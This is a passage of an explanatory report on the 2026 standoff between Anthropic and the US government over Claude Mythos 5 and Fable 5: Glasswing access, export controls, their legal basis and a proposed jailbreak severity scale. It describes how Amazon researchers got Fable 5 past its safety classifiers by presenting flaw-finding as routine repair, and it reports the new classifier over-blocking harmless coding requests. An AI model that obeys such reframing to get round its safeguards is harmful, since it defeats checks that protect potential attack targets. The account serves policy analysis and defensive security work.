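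Despite this goodwill, the White House opposed Anthropic's proposal in late April to add about 70 organisations, for a total of around 120, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). An administration official confirmed that the White House had told the company it disagreed, as Lowenkron and Anderson report in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. The White House cited security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic answered that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was still discussing new participants with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

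No licence was required at that point, so the White House's objection was a request, but Anthropic waited about a month. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, after what it called several weeks of "close collaboration" with the US government and others. The new group had more organisations from power, water and healthcare, which Anthropic said had been thinly represented in the first group. The expansion brought the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), and the company declined to name the new organisations. The Financial Times identified some of them, and its list, repeated by Financial News (2026), included NATO, the European Union's cybersecurity agency and the South Korean companies Samsung Electronics, SK hynix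 and SK Telecom.

| Stage | Organisations | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Launch partners, 7 April | 12, counting Anthropic | Received briefings beforehand |
| Further American software organisations, April | About 40 | Advised on the choice |
| Proposed expansion, late April | About 70 | Objected |
| List submitted some weeks before mid-June | 111, many of them abroad | Approved it |
| Later additions | About 50 | Learned of them from Anthropic after the approval |

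The last two rows total about 160, close to the roughly 150 newcomers that Anthropic announced. The late additions were therefore probably part of the June expansion. If so, officials had approved only about two-thirds of it.

### The South Korean telecoms company

White House officials gave The Washington Post their version of events in mid-June. The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* reports that after they had approved the 111 names, Anthropic told them it had given access to about 50 more organisations, but did not identify them for several days. The administration began to consider export controls, then discovered that one of the additions was a South Korean telecoms company it suspected of links to China. *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China* (Kim, 2026) also reports that Anthropic cut the company off, but that the officials had lost confidence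 in Anthropic's ability to protect sensitive technology. The NSA was pressing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out.

People on Anthropic's side described a smaller incident. A source close to the company told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly ended a telecoms company's access after the government asked it to. According to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, Wired identified the telecoms company as SK Telecom and reported that no one had threatened export controls when the White House made the request. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not brought up Chinese access when it discussed the Fable jailbreak and the controls.

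In both versions, Anthropic acted promptly once asked. They differ on how much the episode influenced the later decision, but both could be accurate, since officials may have been weighing controls for weeks without telling the company. In these accounts, Anthropic's side does not explain the delay over the names. That delay is the more serious complaint, because officials cannot object to participants whose names they do not have.

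The evidence against SK Telecom looks weak. The company said the anonymous claims "lack verified facts" and denied any ties to China. In 2024 it earned about $1.9 million in China and had seven employees there. It once owned roughly 6.6% of the state-owned carrier China Unicom but sold that stake in 2009, and it keeps a small interest in a joint venture from 2004. Tom's Hardware attributed the concern to the parent, SK Group, whose other companies have large interests in China. But SK hynix, which belongs to the same group, received Mythos in the same expansion, and there is no report that Washington objected to it. Officials may have had intelligence about SK Telecom that they could not share. If so, Anthropic could hardly have screened for it, which is a good argument for showing officials the names of companies before giving them access.

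Nobody had published rules for the list. Officials seem to have treated the 111 names they approved as a limit, while Anthropic acted as though it could add names and report them afterwards. A short written agreement could have settled this before any new participant received the model.

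## Amazon's warning about Claude Fable 5 and the export directive

The dispute over the Glasswing names concerned a model that only selected organisations could use. On 9 June 2026, a week after announcing the expansion, Anthropic put a related model, Claude Fable 5, on general sale. The same day, it released Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has many more safeguards.

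When a user asked Fable 5 about hacking, chemistry or biology, filters passed the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. The risk, as Uren (2026) explains in *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence*, was that anyone who found a way past all the filters at once would in effect have Mythos 5.

A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* that the company had told the government the launch date several times and heard no objection. Anthropic later said it had received explicit approval, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company's staff, private firms, the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards.

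One administration official seemed to contradict this in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), saying that officials had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. But he could have meant that they tried on the Friday after the launch, when Fable 5 was already on sale. thezvi presumes so in *American Government Takes Down Claude*, and the other officials' accounts fit that reading, since they begin with Amazon's warning.

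### Thursday, 11 June

Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 in the days after its release, found a way around some of its safeguards and promptly told Anthropic, Herrera and Nolan reported. On Thursday, Andy Jassy mentioned the finding during a previously scheduled call with White House officials about another matter, and they encouraged him to take it to Bessent. When the two spoke that day, Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other developers.

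Herrera and Nolan attributed this to two people familiar with Amazon. Politico gave a different version, quoting a source familiar with Amazon's discussions as saying that the government had asked the company for feedback on the new model. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, relayed Politico's account and added that it was unclear whether Amazon had run its tests at the White House's request or on its own initiative.

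Both versions come from people close to Amazon, and in both, the company did not set out to report its partner. Herrera and Nolan's version is more detailed and may also explain the other one, because the officials asked Jassy to repeat to Bessent what he had just told them. A friendly source could describe that as a request for feedback. If so, Jassy raised the matter unprompted and the government then asked to hear more.

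Amazon has not said whether US officials asked for its advice on Anthropic's models. "It's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks," a spokesperson told several news organisations, describing Amazon as a leading cloud provider and adding that it does not share details of such discussions. This suggests that officials may have approached Amazon, but the statement is about governments in general. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026), a Reuters report published by Arab News, notes that Amazon did not confirm having spoken to officials about Anthropic's models at all.

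Axios reported that Amazon and at least five other companies contacted senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning. GeekWire, citing Axios, put the total at five or more, including Amazon. No report names the other companies or describes what they said. They may have tested Fable 5 themselves, or they may have passed on Amazon's finding, in which case officials received the same evidence from several companies.

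### Friday, 12 June

White House officials met to discuss how to respond, and security researchers began checking Amazon's claims, according to the Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Amazon CEO's Talks with U.S. Officials Triggered Crackdown on Anthropic Models*. An official told Axios that the administration then spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

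Anthropic's account of the day is different. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos because of a "national security threat", and did not explain the threat. Another source told Herrera and Nolan that nobody had raised a national security threat before then. The two accounts would be compatible if the morning's talks were about a jailbreak and officials did not call it a national security matter until 1 p.m. But if Anthropic believed it was discussing a technical report, it would have had little reason to prepare for a shutdown that afternoon.

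The deadline passed at 2:30. In several calls with senior officials, Amodei argued that Amazon had found a narrow bypass that users of other models did not need. On one call, Bessent told him he was making a bad decision, according to the Politico report that Nolan cites. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned Amodei on President Trump's instructions to say that the problem needed a fast solution and that a letter imposing export controls was on its way, a US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Trump had approved the controls despite worrying that they might hinder innovation, a White House official told the Journal.

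The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realising that Anthropic would have to take both models offline, and Lutnick said that was the goal, according to the same US official. By about 10 p.m. customers had lost access to Fable 5, a little more than three days after its launch. Anthropic's other models stayed on sale.

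### What Amazon's researchers found

Anthropic gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, and asked for her opinion. Moussouris set up Microsoft's and the Pentagon's first programmes for paying outsiders who report software flaws, and she sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. She believed she was the only outside expert to have read the report.

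*The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, from Luta Security, states that the researchers used open-source programs with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems but cooperated when they presented the work as routine repair. The researchers then took several steps by hand to turn its answers into scripts that check whether a repair works.

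Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reported that Amazon was mainly concerned that Fable 5 would write proofs of concept, citing people familiar with the company's concerns. A proof of concept is a small program that triggers a software flaw. Engineers need one to check that a repair works, but an attacker can use the same program as the start of a real attack. GeekWire reported that Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, told the Journal that the model had revealed bugs in at least four programs, but that this was still far from dangerous information.

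Anthropic replied on the Friday night that the flaws were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It later reported that in its own tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight models Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

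Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the outcome. However, anyone with the report could check the claim by repeating the requests on models that are on sale, and no official has publicly disputed the result. In its first statement, on 12 June, Anthropic described the bypass as essentially a request to read some code and fix its flaws. It did not mention the exploit code until its second statement, on 30 June, although this was the part of the report most likely to alarm an official.

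Anthropic also explained why a successful bypass need not be dangerous. Its filters, called classifiers, are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block risky requests. The company sets them to block many harmless requests as well, so that a request that slips through is more likely to be harmless than harmful. It made this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In its view, Amazon's researchers had bypassed the filters only for requests within this margin. Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would open up a wide range of hacking tasks at once.

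The filters were open to doubt, though. thezvi pointed out that, according to Anthropic's documentation for the model, the British institute had already demonstrated a substantial jailbreak and said it was making progress towards a universal one.

Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied that the requests were a bypass at all, because defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day. She thought that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence. Nearly 150 security specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, organised it after speaking to technical staff involved in the dispute. Moussouris said that the colleagues who signed with her had not read the report, so the letter is better evidence of how the profession regards such requests than of what Amazon found.

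Anthropic chose Moussouris as its reviewer, which is a reason for some caution, although she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Administration officials dismissed her as a "radical Democrat". That does not address her technical argument, and it is an odd description of someone who advises the department that issued the order.

### Why officials were not persuaded

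David Sacks, Trump's technology adviser, set out the administration's case in a post on X that weekend. He wrote that Fable 5 was Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails failed, the public would have the hacking ability that Anthropic had called too dangerous to release. He said a credible partner of both Anthropic and the administration had bypassed them. According to Sacks, the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused.

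This argument is stronger than critics of the directive usually admit. If the same trick gets the same modest result from GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, that result may be close to the best GPT-5.5 can do, while a more determined user might get much more from Fable 5. An official told Axios that the government did not regard other models as threats because they were below the level Mythos had set. On that view, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models did not address the government's concern.

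But to justify a shutdown, the argument would need evidence that the technique also worked on harder tasks, and nothing public suggests that Amazon or the government produced any. Anthropic said that the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, and that CAISI later examined the original safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Officials complained at least as much about Anthropic's manner. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the government would never have imposed the controls if Anthropic had fixed the flaw or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. Another such source said Anthropic at first maintained that there was no real issue and that it would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the matter.

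Uren sided with the officials on this point. He thought Anthropic had brushed them off when it should have agreed to look at its guardrails again, especially given its standing in Washington. He was equally critical of the government, and said phone calls from Amazon's chief executive were a poor system for managing serious national security risks. With hindsight, he is right that a weekend pause would have harmed Anthropic far less than the nearly three weeks Fable 5 spent offline. But the choice was harder at the time, because Anthropic had 90 minutes to decide and no written explanation of the danger.

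It was unclear what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted. Sacks wrote that the administration would lift them once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. But on the night of the order, an official had told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps in a few weeks. Anthropic could retrain a filter in that time, but it had no control over the government's networks.

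### How the directive worked

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls what American companies may send abroad, under the Export Administration Regulations. It normally changes these rules by publishing a draft and inviting comments. It can also privately notify a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular item. This notice, called an "is informed" letter, takes effect at once. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), BIS had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never before to control access to an AI model.

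In his letter, Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. He gave no reason for the restrictions, as News Times noted in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

Under the deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residence. If a British engineer opened Fable 5 at her desk in San Francisco, in the government's view Anthropic had exported it to Britain. The rule does not count lawful permanent residents as foreign, so some press accounts were wrong to say that only citizens could still use the models.

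Anthropic therefore still had the legal right to serve most of its American customers, but it had no reliable way to check nationality while people were using the model, and the order allowed no time to build one. Checking every user's identity papers would also have been hard to reconcile with their privacy, according to the Wired report reposted as AI News' *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy* (2026). One wrong guess could have been an illegal export, so Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

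The controls also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein noted that these might include some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. Reuters quoted experts who favour export controls on advanced models. One of them, Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California, called the order "not well thought-out" because it stopped even Canadians and Britons at the company from doing their research.

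### Legal objections

Rozenshtein, who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, wrote on 15 June that the legal basis was plausible on its face. Bloomberg published the letter the next day. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* appeared after the letter was public and found the government's position weaker.

The order was much wider than the regulation behind it. Lutnick relied on a section about military intelligence uses in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but he restricted foreigners from every country. He did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would serve. He also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That provision suits a worldwide order better, but it does not make access to a model an export.

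The deemed export rule applies only when a company releases technology or source code, the human-readable form of a program. Someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet sends a question and gets an answer, but the model's weights never leave the servers. BIS said in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein pointed out that the House would hardly have needed a new law if the old one already covered remote use.

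The government could reply in two ways. It could argue that access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because a foreign company might ask the model a huge number of questions and train a copy on the answers, a process called distillation. The essay in Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A skilled person can work backwards from object code to something like the source, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from the deemed export rule. Alternatively, the government could treat some of the answers themselves as controlled technology, such as instructions for building a hacking tool. Rozenshtein considered this arguable, but Lutnick had restricted the models rather than particular answers.

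The directive also faces a free speech objection. The regulations exempt software that has circulated widely, and American courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was on "very shaky legal ground". On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech sued the government, arguing among other things that the models' output counts as informational material.

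The order would probably have been easiest to defend when applied to foreign employees who could handle the model's weights, because giving someone the weights is a release in the usual sense of the word. It looks hardest to defend when applied to ordinary customers, whose access the government most wanted to end. Anthropic complied within hours and did not test whether the order would hold up.

BIS did not formally consult other departments either. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not conducted a review. He said the law did not require one for an "is informed" letter, although those departments do review licence applications. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to single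 companies, S&P Global (2026) reported.

### Whether Amazon's call caused the directive

"It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler told the same hearing. He said the government had evaluated the risks itself and pointed to CAISI as the office that does such work, but he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had called. A US official also told Axios that the government had run its own tests once it saw that the matter needed attention.

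The government had less than a day to check Amazon's findings before it gave Anthropic the ultimatum. The technique was simple, so that was enough time to repeat Amazon's requests and see that they worked. To judge the danger, testers would also have had to try the requests on other models and then try harder tasks on Fable 5. Officials have not said whether anyone ran these additional tests before the letter went out.

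Other evidence suggests the administration was ready to act before Jassy spoke. The NSA had already been pressing for controls. The White House told Axios that it had first threatened Anthropic with controls a couple of weeks earlier, over the telecoms company's access to Mythos. Anthropic's side denied there had been any threat. Albergotti reported that suspicions about a China-linked group using Mythos were part of the reason for the order. A person close to the administration told Wired that Anthropic had lost the White House's trust because of a "confluence of events".

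Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* argued that the directive was already prepared and that Amazon's finding was the last straw. It noted that much of this history came from The Washington Post, which Amazon's executive chairman, Jeff Bezos, owns. A story in which the government had long planned to act is convenient for Amazon. But the Post disclosed the connection, and the White House gave Axios a similar account of the earlier threat.

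The terms of the order also suggest a link to the older dispute over the Glasswing list, which they match more closely than they match Amazon's report. Amazon's bypass would have worked as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, so restricting foreigners was a strange remedy for it. The order also covered Mythos 5, which had few of the safeguards that a jailbreak defeats and was available only to selected partners. But the terms may simply reflect Lutnick's powers. He could require a licence for exports, but he had no obvious power to order a product off the American market.

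Even so, the administration knew the launch date, let the launch go ahead, and took no action against Fable 5 until Thursday. Without Jassy's call, the NSA might have got its controls eventually, but very probably not that Friday. The call gave officials who already distrusted Anthropic a specific complaint from a company they respected, and Anthropic's reply confirmed their low opinion of it.

### Amazon's interests

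Amazon hosted Fable 5, was a Glasswing partner and competed with Anthropic as a developer. It had also invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and planned to invest up to $20 billion more.

Amazon's financial stake in Anthropic makes deliberate sabotage unlikely. Fortune (2026) attributed more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter to Anthropic, which had already filed confidentially to go public. A government ban on Anthropic's best product would have hurt the value of Amazon's stake, and Amazon's Nova models would have had to win a great many customers from Claude to offset that loss.

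Amazon and Anthropic remained partners afterward. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that by late October Amazon had invested $18 billion, and Anthropic had promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the same filings limit Amazon's stake to 12%.

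Officials had good reasons to listen to Amazon. Few companies have the staff to test such a model seriously within two days of its release, and Amazon could compare Fable 5 with Mythos, which most outsiders could not use. Amazon also stood to lose money if officials believed its warning, which normally makes a warning more credible. The simplest explanation for Jassy's conduct, that the finding worried him, may be the right one. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether he expected export controls to follow, though they thought he almost certainly knew how tense relations were between Anthropic and the administration. Amazon stayed out of the later negotiations.

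Some of Amazon's other interests favoured warning the government. As a government supplier, it would have looked bad if attackers had used a weakness it knew about but hadn't reported. Its customers might also have been among the targets. Even an honest adviser in that position may exaggerate a risk, because Amazon would be blamed for failing to give a needed warning, while an unnecessary one would mostly harm Anthropic.

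In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety research firm FAR.AI, compared regulation to sport and said the referee has to be separate from the players. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government can now shut down an American developer whenever a vulnerability turns up, no matter who reports it. Nearly every company able to test a leading model has a stake in the market, so officials can hardly refuse to hear from interested companies. But they can check a company's claim before acting on it and ask the developer for a written answer.

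Officials could also have asked for a wider test. According to Moussouris's description of the report, Amazon's researchers tried their requests on three models, Fable, Mythos and Opus, all made by Anthropic. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about every developer's models, but the report gave officials no way to compare them. Trying the same requests on GPT-5.5, Gemini and Amazon's own Nova would have taken a few hours and shown whether the behavior was a fault in Fable 5 or something that most good models do.

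The calls from the other companies are harder to judge. Reporters identified Amazon within a day or two, so the public could weigh its warning against its investments. Nobody has named the rest, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's direct competitors were among them.

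## How the directive was lifted and what Anthropic promised

After the weekend of the shutdown, Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Set to Meet Trump Officials Over AI Security Concerns* (2026) reported that company executives planned to meet Commerce Department officials on Monday, 15 June. The first talks settled nothing, but Anthropic, which had denounced the order on Friday, softened its public tone, according to Citizen Digital's *No breakthrough in Anthropic talks with Trump administration*.

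By Thursday the two sides were also discussing how to judge jailbreaks in general. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, and Tom Brown, a co-founder, led the talks for the company, according to *White House Works With Anthropic on AI Model Security Rules* (2026). The two sides wanted common benchmarks for future cases, covering how far a user had got past the safeguards, what abilities this exposed and the practical consequences. At that week's G7 summit in France, other AI companies and several national leaders had asked for government rules on measuring such risks.

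President Trump then told Axios that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" and that Amodei had responded very quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). His remarks undercut his own officials' complaints and probably made it easier for the Commerce Department to settle. A week earlier, people close to the administration had accused the company of a lack of seriousness.

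### The partial return of Mythos 5

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Brown that "certain trusted partners" could have access to Mythos 5 again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported the letter and put the number at more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Lutnick listed them in an annex and dropped the licence requirement for their foreign employees and Anthropic's.

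The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's foreign engineers could therefore use Mythos, which had few safeguards, but not Fable 5, which had many. Allowing Mythos back first made some sense because officials could check a list of about a hundred organisations fairly quickly. Fable 5 would go to anyone with an account, so its safety depended on filters that Anthropic was still changing.

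The annex also gave officials a definite list of who had the model, which they had lacked during the dispute over Project Glasswing's new members. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time".

### The lifting of the controls

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June in another letter to Brown, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The official reason was a new evaluation of "diversion risks" by the department's export bureau. In export control, diversion means that goods reach a user or serve a purpose that the government has not allowed. The term fits the suspicions about Chinese access to Mythos better than a jailbreak, which a legitimate customer could use.

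Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Although no law required Anthropic to get a model approved, Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide on Wednesday, 1 July. It took longer to return to the clouds of Google, Microsoft and Amazon, the company whose report had set off the shutdown. Anthropic promised to restore it there as quickly as possible. GovConWire's *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* described that work as under way, and *Fable’s Return and Fallout* puts the return on all three clouds soon after 1 July.

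Access to Mythos 5 returned more slowly, although it no longer needed a licence either. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it had restored the model for the American organisations approved four days earlier and was still coordinating with the government about its other partners, including those abroad. Officials therefore still had a say in who received Mythos 5, though they no longer enforced it through licensing.

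### The new classifier

As a technical concession, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier to recognise and block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic said the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the answer may be too vague to help an attacker. This figure does not measure how well Fable 5 resists new techniques, and Anthropic did not publish the number or variety of attempts behind it.

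CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* states that CAISI also verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's post reports only the overall assessment. If CAISI did consider the original safeguards that strong, its finding supports the return of Fable 5 but makes the shutdown harder to justify.

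When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and, as before, passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 is one of the weaker models that had matched Amazon's results in Anthropic's tests, so on that evidence the new filter keeps very little from an attacker. The filter may still be useful, because someone might have developed the bypass into a way to reach Fable 5's stronger abilities, but nobody has published evidence of that.

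Anthropic admitted that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and said it would refine the classifier. Within days, some users complained of tighter limits on coding and of blocked questions about basic biology, although the biology complaints presumably concerned other filters. The Resilient Cyber article describes the filter moving its author from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 while he was looking for research papers on jailbreaks. Anthropic did not say how often such mistakes happen, so outsiders have only anecdotes to compare with the 99% figure.

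### What the letter required and what Anthropic volunteered

Lutnick's letter and Anthropic's post appeared on the same day and overlap, but their terms differ. The letter set three conditions, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), which relied on Reuters having seen the letter. Anthropic's promises were longer and more detailed.

| Subject | Conditions in Lutnick's letter | Promises in Anthropic's post |
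|---|---|---|
| Security risks | Detect and address them proactively | Watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock; begin first countermeasures at once in the gravest cases |
| Reporting | Report any malicious activity to the government | Notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse; share new safeguards for testing; send threat reports before publication |
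| New models | Cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models | Give chosen agencies earlier access to models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help |
| Joint research | None reported | Dedicated teams and a "significant" allocation of computing power |
| Industry rules | None reported | Work towards a shared voluntary standard and contribute tests to it |

Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or if "circumstances change", so he could act even if the company kept its word. The post gives no figures for Anthropic's additional promises, such as how many days of early access officials will get, how much computing power they can use or how soon they will hear about a jailbreak. Early access is for models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and Anthropic would presumably be the first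 to judge which ones do.

Anthropic acknowledged that its list included both existing work and new proposals. It had already been giving American testers early access for nearly two years. It also disclosed that it had spent ten weeks working with the White House, Treasury, Commerce and the security agencies on the approach behind the June order. That work began in late April, so the company was helping officials design a review process when Lutnick shut its models down.

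The reporting duty looks like the most likely source of another dispute. The condition covers "any malicious activity", which could include every clumsy request for a phishing email, but Anthropic offered to report only significant cases. If officials read the condition literally, they could say Anthropic was in breach from the first day.

Anthropic also made its offers under pressure. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, pointed out that the company was preparing to go public and that investors would worry about a government able to switch off its products at will. Going to court might have removed that threat, since several lawyers doubted that the directive was legal, but it would have taken time. Anthropic settled instead, which got its models back online sooner but meant that no court ruled on whether the government had that power.

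### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Sacks had said the administration would lift the controls once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. That condition would not work as a general rule, because there will always be another jailbreak. According to Resilient Cyber, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, published a proof in June that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt. Officials and developers therefore need a way to tell which jailbreaks are urgent.

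Anthropic announced on 30 June that it was drafting a scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. They based it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. Anthropic published an early version, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), within days of Fable 5's return. The levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

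| Criterion | A low score | A high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the attacker gets beyond existing tools | Public tools or weaker models do as well | Expert-level output, or a great saving of time for experts |
| Breadth: how many kinds of attack the technique helps with | One vulnerability only | Many different targets and methods |
| Ease of weaponisation: the work needed to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
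| Discoverability: how easily an attacker can learn the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder who keeps it secret | Already public |

Reviewers add up the four scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise but not lower. They may raise it, for example, if the model has revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software or if nobody can fix the jailbreak soon. If capability gain is zero, they stop scoring and rate the finding CJS-0.

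In a hypothetical case, a researcher gets a new model to point out flaws in the software of hospital infusion pumps, including some that no other public model can find. Specialists could work much faster with this help, so capability gain might score 3 out of 4. Her method works on several brands of pump but on nothing else, so breadth gets a middling score. The method takes a practised user dozens of attempts, and she has told only the developer, so the last two scores are low. The total probably falls near the middle of the scale.

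If someone later posts a polished version of the jailbreak online that works on the first try, its ease and discoverability rise sharply, which raises its CJS level even though the model hasn't changed. A year later, ordinary models may also be able to find these flaws. If they can, the jailbreak provides no capability gain and counts as CJS-0, however many people know about it.

Anthropic illustrated the same effect with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed it before then would have been serious, but every scanner now detects the flaw. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of the company's other examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's caution across many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, while a database attack found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

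By November the effort had reached the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body started in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum's *Publications* page lists papers up to the end of July, with none on rating jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* on 10 November that the Forum was proposing a CVSS-style rating system based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These closely match three of Anthropic's criteria, so the proposal very likely grew out of the summer's draft. The Forum's involvement matters because it brings in OpenAI and Meta, which were not among Glasswing's launch partners. But the system was still a proposal, and no government is publicly known to have agreed to act on the scores.

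### Whether the scale would have changed the June decision

Amazon's finding would probably have rated CJS-0 under Anthropic's draft scale. Anthropic's tests indicated that weaker models could do the same, and if so, the capability gain would be zero and the other scores would not count. This rule formalizes much the same argument that Anthropic had made on the night of the directive.

The administration could have accepted Anthropic's scale and still disagreed with the rating it produced. Officials were less worried about the flaws Amazon had found than about the Mythos-level abilities behind the filters. In the June talks, the first benchmark was how far a user had got past the safeguards. Anthropic's draft has no separate criterion for this. The closest is breadth, but it adds nothing to the rating if the technique has so far produced only ordinary results. A bypass that might lead to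 more dangerous results could therefore be rated zero until someone showed that it did. Reviewers may raise a rating at their discretion, but the draft's examples of when to do so do not include this case.

The scale would probably not have prevented the letter. Anthropic had 90 minutes to answer the government's ultimatum, and officials had other reasons to act, including the row over the South Korean telecoms company. A rating would also not have bound the export bureau, which said it did not have to consult even other departments. But the scale might well have shortened the shutdown, because officials would have known to try Amazon's requests on other companies' models, and Anthropic would have known what it had to disprove.

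### Cloud providers as authors of the scale

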